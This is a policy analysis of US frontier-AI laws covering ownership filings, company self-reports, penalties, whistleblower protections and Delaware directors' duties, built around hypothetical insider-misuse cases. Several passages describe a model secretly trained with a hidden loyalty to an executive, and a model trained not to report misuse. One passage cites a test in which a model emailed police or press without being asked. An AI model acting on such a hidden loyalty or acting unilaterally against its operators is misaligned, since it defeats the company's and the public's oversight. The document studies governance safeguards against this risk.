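
### Ownership filings in New York and Illinois

From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current ownership filing. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of at least 50%. The developer must also name three people who will answer official inquiries. In New York, the filing is required by the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, which also requires a new filing whenever a material fact changes.

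The filing would not reveal a hidden loyalty or private use of the model. It could help an investigator who suspected a hidden loyalty, because large owners are obvious candidates for the person who benefits. It would help less with private use, where investigators need to know who has access to the model.

Ownership is also a poor guide to control. A hired chief executive may own 1% of the company but have complete authority over its models. Founders often hold shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has long controlled most of the votes at Meta while owning a much smaller share of the company. If a private company goes public, the state filing no longer lists a founder who owns 30% of it, although federal securities filings would normally still show the stake. A more useful form would require developers to name who can appoint and dismiss the board, and who can order changes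 to a model.

### Who writes the reports

The company writes all four disclosures, and the staff who prepare them ultimately work for the chief executive. In the hidden-loyalty case, honest staff could send California every required document on time, and the state might still not learn of the loyalty. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to enter a company, question its engineers or demand its logs. The attorney general can investigate, but usually needs some reason to start. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

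The reporting duties cover only catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents, so even an honest board would normally not have to report discovering a loyalty that merely slanted the model's advice.

The best argument for self-reporting is that it forces wrongdoers to lie to hide what they did. All three laws forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also forbidden from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. If the chief executive in the hidden-loyalty case has bypassed approvals that the company promised in its framework, the company's next claim to be following the framework is false. The attorney general could sue over that claim without proving what the secret training did to the model.

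The duty also makes it easier for subordinates to refuse to hide facts from the government. A head of safety told to leave out an awkward fact, who might otherwise treat this as an ordinary decision about wording, would be helping the company break the law and could refuse on a lawyer's advice. An executive who wants a false report therefore has to find someone willing to write it or deceive the person who does, which makes a secret harder to keep, much as requiring a second approver does.

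A ban on false statements works only if a developer says something specific enough to be false. "We take insider risk seriously" commits the company to very little. A company is usually safer saying nothing than lying, although leaving out an important fact can make the rest of a report misleading. The laws also excuse statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If the chief executive knows about a scheme to give a model a hidden loyalty but the report's author does not, a court would have to decide whose good faith counts. It should be the chief executive's, at least if they approved the report. Otherwise an executive could protect the company by keeping its safety staff ignorant.

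### What a violation costs

A large developer has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so California's maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of its revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the penalty is at most 0.005%.

A developer that failed to send four quarterly summaries would owe at most $4 million in California and $10 million in New York or Illinois, where the maximum is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $10 million fine is 2% of revenue for a company just above the threshold, but 0.05% for the $20 billion company. Under the EU's AI Act, the larger company could be fined up to $600 million. Failing to file an ownership statement in New York or Illinois costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, though other penalties may also apply.

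In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the larger penalties, as Latham & Watkins confirms for Illinois. These penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents and tell the truth, but SB 53 sets no penalty for failing to do either.

Bad publicity and an investigation may worry a company more than these penalties. But the company bears both the penalty and the publicity, so neither necessarily hurts the insider. An executive who expects to gain enormous influence from a secretly loyal model is very unlikely to be deterred by a $1 million loss to shareholders.

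A legislature could make individual officers liable instead. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to personally certify its financial reports. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the false certification was wilful. An AI law could require the chief executive and the head of safety to certify each summary of internal use. They would state that they knew of no training meant to favour a particular person, no unrestricted version missing from the summary, and no user exempt from monitoring. The executives in both cases would then have to disclose what they had done, refuse to sign, or commit a crime by signing a false certification.

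The requirement for such signatures put real pressure on a subordinate at HealthSouth, an American hospital company, but prosecutors still had to prove what the chief executive knew. The finance chief, Weston Smith, balked at certifying false accounts in August 2002, when the requirement was new. He eventually signed, but went to federal prosecutors the following March. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Richard Scrushy, who ran HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. His lawyers blamed subordinates, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

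Personal liability could also make reports worse. Officers afraid of prison might have lawyers strip out everything informative, or avoid asking questions whose answers they would have to disclose. Good candidates might turn down the job of head of safety. A legislature could reduce these problems by reserving criminal penalties for knowing falsehoods and punishing less serious cases with civil fines that the company may not reimburse. The head of safety's signature is probably the more valuable of the two, since that officer has less to gain from the scheme and more reason to look into it before signing.

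### What a better report would ask

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes the content that the statutes leave out. Its fifteen questions cover the capabilities of internal models, how staff use them, the safeguards on them and how the company governs them. A developer would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly. The public would get a general summary, while regulators and trusted outside experts would receive the sensitive details.

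Two of the questions would be especially useful against insiders. One is roughly how many employees have access to internal models, how senior they are, and whether access comes in tiers. In the private-use case, an honest answer would mention that a few people around one executive have access that nobody else has. The other is what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how. If the answer is 40%, the engineers in the hidden-loyalty case would have many opportunities to make changes that no human expert reviews.

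To limit the burden on companies, Charnock and colleagues prioritize four questions, including the one about reviewing training changes but not the one about access. Leaving out access is the wrong choice for the risk of insider misuse, because a list of access tiers takes little work to produce and is hard to explain away. Their definition of an internal model would also miss a model that an executive reserved for attacking rivals, because it covers models that do work such as AI research or running the company's core systems.

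They acknowledge that outsiders would find the reports hard to verify, but think developers have "only weak incentives to mislead" because published frameworks create a written record that could later expose them. This is plausible for a company that expects to deal with regulators for decades, but much less so for an executive who has a secret to protect and may control what the company writes.

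Companies have other reasons to resist reporting. Reports on computing power could reveal their research strategy, and news that one developer had moved most of its computing to internal research might push rivals to do the same. A company that must disclose unflattering findings may also stop looking for them. Sending details only to regulators avoids much of the first two problems, but companies might still stop looking. Requiring them to answer a fixed list of questions would help, because they could no longer avoid reporting by not making an assessment.

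Support for oversight of companies' internal AI use grew during 2026. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Under that principle, the law would cover the private-use case even if the company never released the model. The same month, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers tell the federal government how they use AI to build new models, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Such a rule would be most relevant to the hidden-loyalty case once AI agents can do the engineers' work.

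*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's review of the year since SB 53 passed, defends the law's basic bargain, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. It calls the law a critical first step and says that California must become better able to evaluate those claims and ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents. For insider misuse, checking companies' claims matters far more than trusting them, but it is the part of the bargain California has developed least. Even a well-staffed office cannot verify a claim about training if it sees only the company's summary.

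New York could act first without passing another statute. Its law lets the office in charge consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. From 2027, the office could ask every large developer to report who has unmonitored access to its strongest models and who approved that access. Unmonitored access to a model capable of a major cyberattack is plainly relevant to catastrophic risk, though a developer might object that the question goes beyond that risk.

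## Protecting employees who report misuse by their superiors

The two engineers in the hidden-loyalty case know what the company's reports to the state leave out. If either told the attorney general, investigators would learn of the loyalty without having to find it in the model's weights. But that engineer would be accusing the person who controls their job and the value of their shares. Whistleblower laws are meant to reduce this risk by forbidding employers to punish people who report.

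A law protecting these employees has to specify whom it covers, what they may report, who may receive the report, how strong their grounds must be, and what happens to an employer that punishes them for reporting. It protects an employee from retaliation only if the employee and the report meet all of the first four requirements.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

AI companies pay much of their staff's wages in equity. Until 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. William Saunders, a former safety researcher there, told a US Senate hearing that the agreement also forbade them to tell anyone they had signed it, according to San Francisco Public Press. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch,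 *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". LawAI, a legal research institute, quotes their argument that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. The employees asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism of the company over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

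The hidden-loyalty case fits their complaint closely, because training a secret loyalty into a model may break no law.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

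### One engineer under SB 53

Suppose one of the two engineers regrets the secret training and wants to report it. The employee chapter of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Training models may not count. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes a broad reading that would cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, and a narrow one that would cover only staff who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to choose between them. A chief executive could also pick two engineers with no safety duties to do the training.

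Even if the chapter covers the engineer, the report must concern either a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's main duties. A secret loyalty could meet the first test if it might lead to a deadly cyberattack, but not if it only slants business advice. The second test is more promising if the secret training broke a promise in the company's framework, such as a two-person approval rule. The engineer would then do better to report that breach than to argue that the loyalty is dangerous.

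The engineer may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The chief executive is the engineer's ultimate superior, so the attorney general is the safest choice. LawAI notes that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, and that the chapter does not expressly protect anyone who goes to the press, even if the danger is imminent.

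The engineer needs only "reasonable cause to believe" the report is true, and so is still protected after an honest mistake. Someone who carried out the training has excellent grounds for that belief, stronger than those of a colleague who had only noticed an unexplained gap in the training records.

### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. Every month, the company must update the employee who made the report on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

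This exception gives employees limited protection. It removes the company's obligation to show the report to the accused chief executive, but it does not forbid anyone to do so. It also applies only if the employee has accused an officer or director. If an engineer cautiously wrote that "someone" had altered the training data, the exception would not apply, and the chief executive would receive the report along with the other recipients.

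The law doesn't specify who must run the channel. LawAI warns that employees may not trust one run by the company's lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or by an executive whom a report might accuse. It adds that companies can probably work out who wrote many of the reports, and that nothing expressly bars them from trying. In the hidden-loyalty case this would be easy, since only two people besides the chief executive know the secret. The channel is better suited to a concern that dozens of people share.

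Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under this chapter if the company identified and dismissed them.

### If the company retaliates

The engineer would first have to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment, even if it was not the main reason. The company would then have to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This is a much heavier burden than showing that its explanation is plausible. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that similar wording in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not require an employee to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

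A court can also order the company to suspend the punishment while the case continues, if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The court must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees into silence. The company cannot put the order on hold by appealing.

Lawyers disagree about whether employees can recover damages for retaliation under California's AI law. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises employers that covered employees may sue for damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law's whistleblower chapter does not provide for compensatory or punitive damages, and predicts litigation over this. According to LawAI, the penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. That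 is 0.002% of yearly revenue for a company just large enough to count as a large frontier developer.

The engineer's more serious problem is having taken part. The company could probably prove that it would dismiss anyone who secretly tampered with its main model, whether or not they later confessed. SB 53 protects the engineer's report but gives no immunity for the conduct reported. Competition law addresses a similar problem by offering leniency to the first member of a price-fixing cartel who confesses, because the people who know most about a conspiracy usually belong to it. An AI statute could likewise bar the dismissal and prosecution of the first engineer to report a secret loyalty, without protecting the executive who ordered it.

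### What California's general law adds

An engineer not covered by SB 53's employee chapter can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right. Section 1102.5 covers all employees and protects reports of any breach of state or federal law to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Because SB 53 made it illegal for developers to break many of their promises, section 1102.5 now protects any employee who reports that a developer has violated its framework or lied about its compliance. This may be SB 53's most valuable contribution for whistleblowers.

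The general law also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. If the training was illegal, an engineer who refused at the start would be in a much better position than one who confessed a month later. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) points out that employers may not adopt policies that prevent protected reports. SB 53 separately bans contracts that would stop covered employees from making such reports.

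But the general law does not protect a warning about something dangerous that is legal, such as a hidden loyalty that breaks no law, framework or promise to customers. It also does not protect reports by contractors, although LawAI thinks that some who work full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are really employees.

The state's hotline is a useful supplement. Callers can report companies for breaching their duties to shareholders as well as for breaking the law, and the attorney general must keep callers' identities confidential during the initial review.

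### The September 2025 amendments

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers, San Francisco Public Press found when it compared the versions. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025, in the last weeks before the bill passed, narrowed this to employees with incident-risk duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) states that the chapter does not protect outside auditors or "red-teamers", who attack a model to find its weaknesses. These may be the only outsiders who see an unreleased model.

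San Francisco Public Press argued that the law gives a misleading impression of broad protection. It is right about who qualifies, but it overstates the problem when it says that employees are protected only after harm has occurred or if they predict a catastrophe. The statute protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk before anyone suffers harm, and all employees who report a breach of the law.

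Supporters of the narrower text also had reasons for their position. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which cosponsored the bill, told the paper that broad protection might encourage unfair accusations and expose trade secrets. Business groups told the committee that existing law was enough and that tying protection to illegal conduct sets a clear standard. The trade-secret concern is a fair argument against protecting disclosures to the press, but a much weaker one against protecting a contractor who speaks confidentially to the attorney general.

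### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature included whistleblower protections in the first version of the RAISE Act, but the final law omits them, as MultiState confirms. The state's general whistleblower law still gives New York employees broader protection in some respects than Californians have. It covers former employees and individual contractors as well as current staff, and protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if nothing illegal has happened. LawAI notes that serious harm to one person can be enough.

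New York normally expects employees to make a good-faith effort to notify their employer before going to a public body. They are exempt if they reasonably believe their supervisor already knows about the problem and will not fix it, which fits the hidden-loyalty case well. But a model that quietly favours the chief executive's companies endangers nobody's health or safety, so the engineer would again have to identify a law that was broken.

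Illinois followed California in giving special protection to staff responsible for incident risk, but it defines an incident more narrowly. Like New York, Illinois has a general whistleblower law. Since 2025, the Illinois law has also protected good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

### The federal proposals

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored a House version. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues described the proposals as still pending in August. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that Congress had enacted them.

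| | SB 53's employee chapter | California's general law | New York's general law | Federal AI whistleblower bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for incident risk | All employees | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Current and former employees, independent contractors |
| What | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of law | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A breach of federal law, or a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, including to national security |
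| To whom | Attorney general, federal authority, superior, or covered colleague who can investigate | Government agency, superior, or colleague who can investigate | Supervisor or public body | Regulator, attorney general, Congress, superior, or colleague who can investigate |
| Grounds | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief |

The federal bill would clearly cover the engineer. If the Defense Department used the secretly loyal model, the engineer could report a danger to national security without identifying a broken law. An employee who won would get their job back, double their lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

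The bill, though, protects a report of a danger only if the employer has failed to "appropriately respond" to it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object that this would make employees prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and let an employer defend itself by pointing to any token measure. The engineer would have even more trouble proving an inadequate response. The company's honest staff have not responded to the loyalty because they do not know about it, and the chief executive is unlikely to have documented a decision to ignore it.

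Gitau and colleagues propose deleting those words. They also propose protecting employees who refuse orders they reasonably believe to be illegal, and fining companies up to 1% of their worldwide revenue for retaliation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $200 million, 20,000 times California's maximum penalty. Courts would presume retaliation if an employer punished an employee within 90 days of a report, unless the employer proved otherwise. A ban on threatening a worker's visa status would matter to the many AI researchers who depend on an employer to stay in the United States.

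In August, Sayidali and colleagues identified three gaps in the bills. First, the bills stop a company from enforcing a secrecy agreement against someone who has already reported, but they don't help an employee who stays silent for fear of a lawsuit. An SEC rule makes imposing such an agreement an offence in itself, and one case under it led to an $18 million penalty. Sayidali and colleagues want the same rule for AI. They also want the bills to protect unpaid outside testers and to state expressly that taking away equity counts as retaliation. The last change would have covered the threat that Kokotajlo faced.

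Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan included whistleblower protections in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released in June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) summarises these as covering reports of "AI violations", meaning breaches of federal law related to AI. The text that Representative Trahan's office (2026) published also protects, by cross-reference, the kinds of disclosure that federal civil servants may make, which include substantial dangers to public health and safety and any "abuse of authority". Under a literal reading, an engineer could report a chief executive for abusing authority over a model without showing that anyone was in danger. But Congress wrote that phrase for government offices, so a court might refuse to apply it to a private company.

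For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. California's general whistleblower law would survive because it applies to every industry. But if SB 53's duties lapsed, employees would have fewer breaches of law to report. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

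### Whether whistleblower laws work

Employees exposed 17% of the alleged frauds in the study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales. Of those whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. The sample leaves out people whose employers quietly fixed the problem, so it probably exaggerates how badly employees usually fare when they speak up inside a company. It is a better guide to what would happen to someone who accused a chief executive.

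The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave employees of public companies a right to complain to the Labor Department about retaliation. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the legal scholar Richard Moberly analysed more than 700 decisions from its first three years. Employees won 3.6% of the cases that investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went on to a judge. These rates exclude settlements, and some of the complaints must have been weak, but Moberly found that officials had read the Act's protections too narrowly. According to Gitau and colleagues, the department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the public company. Congress closed that gap in 2010. SB 53's uncertain definition of a covered employee could lead to similar disputes.

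Rewards seem to encourage reporting more than job protection alone does. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues compared healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and such rewards are common, with other industries. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere. Healthcare also differs from other industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

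In 2010, Congress created rewards for reporting securities violations. Berger and Lee's *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022) compared companies newly exposed to a reward programme with companies that already faced similar state laws, and estimated that the new programme made accounting fraud 12% to 22% less likely. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a firm that represents whistleblowers, reports in *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* that tips led to nearly $53 billion, or about 70%, of the money the government recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023. That figure does not show how much of the fraud would have been discovered without the tips.

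The federal AI whistleblower bill offers no rewards, as the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* acknowledges. Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine would not be enough. Thirty percent of California's maximum penalty is $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo risked. A percentage also gives an employee a reason to delay reporting while the violation and the resulting fine grow. A fixed payment for the first verified report of a secret loyalty would avoid both problems, but it would also attract false accusations, and the state would need experts who could distinguish them from true ones.

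### When no employee knows

All these laws depend on an employee knowing about the misuse. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a scheme has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. If only two know, the chance is 19%. Better protection and a reward might raise each person's chance to 30%, which would raise the chance of a report from those two to 51%. If AI agents did all the work and only the chief executive knew, the chance of a report would be zero however good the law was.

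A legislature could respond by requiring companies to notify, say, five employees outside the requester's team of each training run on a widely used model and each grant of access to a version without safeguards. The notice would state who had ordered it, what it was for and which data or users it involved. These employees would have no veto, so the rule would cause less delay than an approval requirement. The same arithmetic then gives a 41% chance of a report at the lower rate and 83% at the higher one.

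Those figures hold only if the five recognise a problem when they see it. Unless the five were selected at random, the chief executive could choose loyal friends. The chief executive could also give them a false account, but that would break the law, so anyone who later noticed a mismatch with the training records would have a definite violation to report. Like an approval rule, the duty would have to be limited to a few serious actions.

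A company that replaced its engineers with AI agents could give the agents a way to report what they had done. No US whistleblower law covers them, because a model is not an employee. In tests described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the model sometimes emailed the police or the press about evidence of serious wrongdoing without being asked, if it had the tools and an instruction to act boldly. Anthropic warned that this could go wrong when the model had incomplete or misleading information. A safer arrangement would let agents send concerns only to a designated group, such as an independent board committee and an outside auditor, who would check the concerns against the company's records.

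Reporting by AI agents might work well against a careless executive who used the company's ordinary models. Agents have direct access to the instructions they receive, and they don't risk losing income or a visa by reporting them. But an executive who controls training could train the model not to report misuse, or use an older version that was never trained to report it. A model already trained to be loyal to the executive would not report it either. The executive could also describe this secret training as a safety experiment, since researchers do run experiments that look just like it.

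False alarms would burden the committee every day. If 30,000 agents each did ten tasks a day and wrongly reported one task in 10,000, the committee would receive 30 mistaken reports a day. That is 210 a week, about four times as many transcripts as Anthropic's staff were reading in August 2026. The company could limit the channel to work on weights, safeguards and unrestricted access, where there are fewer tasks and a missed report would do more harm.

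A person would still have to act on the agent's report. An employee who passed it to the attorney general would need reasonable cause to believe it, and a company's lawyers would argue that a model's report is not enough, since models generate false information. The employee would be much safer if the report cited a specific entry in a log that the chief executive could not alter.

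## Duties on directors, and who can overrule a chief executive

In most companies only the board of directors can dismiss the chief executive. A board that learned of a hidden loyalty could act the same day, without waiting for a regulator or a court. SB 53 gives directors some of the information they need by requiring large developers to share employees' anonymous reports with them every quarter. State corporate law determines what directors must then do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are all Delaware companies, so Delaware law applies to them.

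### Loyalty and oversight in Delaware law

Directors and officers owe their company a duty of loyalty. They must act in good faith for the benefit of the company and its shareholders, and may not use its property for private ends. They also owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before making a decision. Courts do not hold directors liable for a decision that turned out badly if they made it in good faith and by a rational process. A company may excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

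The directors in the hidden-loyalty case made no decision about the secret training, because nobody told them about it. Their relevant duty is oversight, which comes from a Delaware Court of Chancery ruling, *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had to pay about $250 million after its employees allegedly paid doctors for referring patients, and shareholders wanted the directors to cover the loss. Chancellor William Allen thought the shareholders would very probably have lost at trial, and he approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. But he concluded that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a reporting system that gives them timely information, including about whether the company is obeying the law.

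Under the courts' current test, directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up such a system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Shareholders must prove bad faith in either case, so the Delaware Supreme Court treats the breach as a form of disloyalty.

The board in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) may have failed the test. Three people died after eating Blue Bell Creameries ice cream contaminated with listeria. Managers had told the board about general operations and some favourable safety results, but the complaint alleged that no board committee dealt with food safety, the board had no schedule for discussing it, and managers did not pass on alarming reports. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold little except ice cream. The case later settled for $60 million.

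In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. The law firm McCarter & English notes in *The Court of Chancery Finds That Non-Director Officers Have Oversight Duties* that the court considered this a natural extension of earlier cases. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. Officers must look for warning signs in their own areas and deal with them or report them upward. If they have credible evidence that the company is breaking the law, they cannot dismiss it as somebody else's responsibility.

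At an AI company, the head of security is much more likely than a director to notice that the records of a training run are missing. If the chief executive is the suspect, the head of security has to report this to the board.

### Who may sue, and why they usually lose

Allen called the oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win. The court asks whether the directors tried to maintain a reporting system, so showing that the system failed is not enough. Allen also wrote that directors may assume their employees are honest unless they have grounds to suspect deception. In *Desimone v. Barrows* (2007), managers had deliberately kept information about stock options from the board's audit committee, and the court dismissed the oversight claim.

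A few claims against directors do lead to settlements. In 2021, insurers for Boeing's directors paid $237.5 million to settle a claim over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people.

The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. A shareholder can sue on the company's behalf only after asking the board to sue or showing that at least half the directors could not consider that request impartially. The court applied this rule in its *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* (2023), dismissing the claim against Fairhurst five weeks after deciding that he might be liable. The shareholders had never asked the board to sue him, and they had no viable claim against the directors that would have excused them from asking.

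In the Blue Bell case, the trial judge found that directors holding eight of the board's fifteen votes could be impartial, which left the shareholder one vote short. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed about one of them, W.J. Rankin. He had worked at the company for 28 years, and the family that ran it had led a fundraising effort that resulted in a college naming a building after him.

Customers and members of the public cannot bring these claims, but employees can if they own shares. In March 2025, Delaware narrowed the records that shareholders may normally inspect before suing, mostly to formal documents such as board minutes, where a secret training run will not appear.

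### The test cases in corporate law

The chief executive in the hidden-loyalty case has breached the duty of loyalty, whether or not the training was a crime. The company could dismiss the executive, recover any profits from the scheme and sue for the damage it caused.

The honest directors are much less likely to be liable. A shareholder could argue that model integrity is as critical to an AI company as food safety is to an ice cream maker, and that the board had no way of learning who was changing the models. A regular security report to the board would probably defeat that argument, even if the chief executive had misled the person who wrote it.

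Claims that directors failed in their oversight duties usually concern breaches of the law, and courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for missing a business risk. A secret loyalty in a model may not itself break the law, but skipping an approval that the company promised in its SB 53 framework does break it, so directors need some system for detecting such a breach.

In the private-use case, breaking into a competitor's network is a crime, and an executive who knowingly makes the company commit a crime is disloyal even if the company profits. Compiling a file on the regulator from public records is less clearly disloyal. An executive who wants the file for personal influence is misusing company property, but one who wants it to help the company win a permit could call it ordinary lobbying research, and a court would probably not interfere. Damages are also an awkward remedy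 because influence over a regulator is hard to price.

In the open-direction case, the founder directs the company openly and controls enough votes to choose its directors. Like a director, a controlling shareholder who directs a company's business owes it loyalty, but a founder who acts openly and takes no money is hard to sue. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a minority shareholder complained that Philip Wrigley, who owned about 80% of the Chicago Cubs baseball team, refused to install lights for night games. Wrigley allegedly believed that baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the effect on the neighbourhood. An Illinois court declined to intervene because the shareholder had shown no fraud, illegality or conflict of interest. A founder who argues that a chatbot with distinctive politics will attract customers has at least as good a defence. If the founder owns all the shares,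 there is no other shareholder to complain.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the board's six members removed Altman, who was also a director, and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair. They had the legal power to do this without consulting investors, and Microsoft, the largest investor, learned of the decision just before the public did.

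Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned. Many employees stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares, which the crisis had put in doubt. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, signed the letter too. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors left the board.

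Nobody alleged that Altman had used a model for his own purposes. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm's review later found that the board had acted within its discretion when it removed him, but that his conduct did not require removal.

The directors had enough votes to remove Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff or its main investor. They also gave hardly any specific reasons for removing him, so employees had little to weigh against their loyalty to him and the value of their shares. A board that could show employees a reliable log of a secret training run would have a better chance of keeping their support.

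Blue Bell's directors gave way under less pressure. They voted to separate the jobs of chief executive and chairman, both of which Paul Kruse held. When Kruse threatened to resign as chief executive, they voted to give him both jobs back.

AI agents could make a mass resignation less of a threat, because they could keep the company running. But this would help the board only if the agents followed its instructions. If the company's main model had a hidden loyalty to the chief executive, dismissing that person might not stop the model from serving them. The directors would need a way to cut off the executive's access immediately, and an older version of the model that they could trust.

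### Who chooses the directors now

Altman's removal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the original plan, said the plan would have turned the nonprofit into a separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety. OpenAI changed the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025, it put its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and left the nonprofit in control.

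The conditions that California and Delaware placed on OpenAI's recapitalization appear in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) and in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings. At least one other member of the nonprofit's board had to be off the company's board by October 2026.

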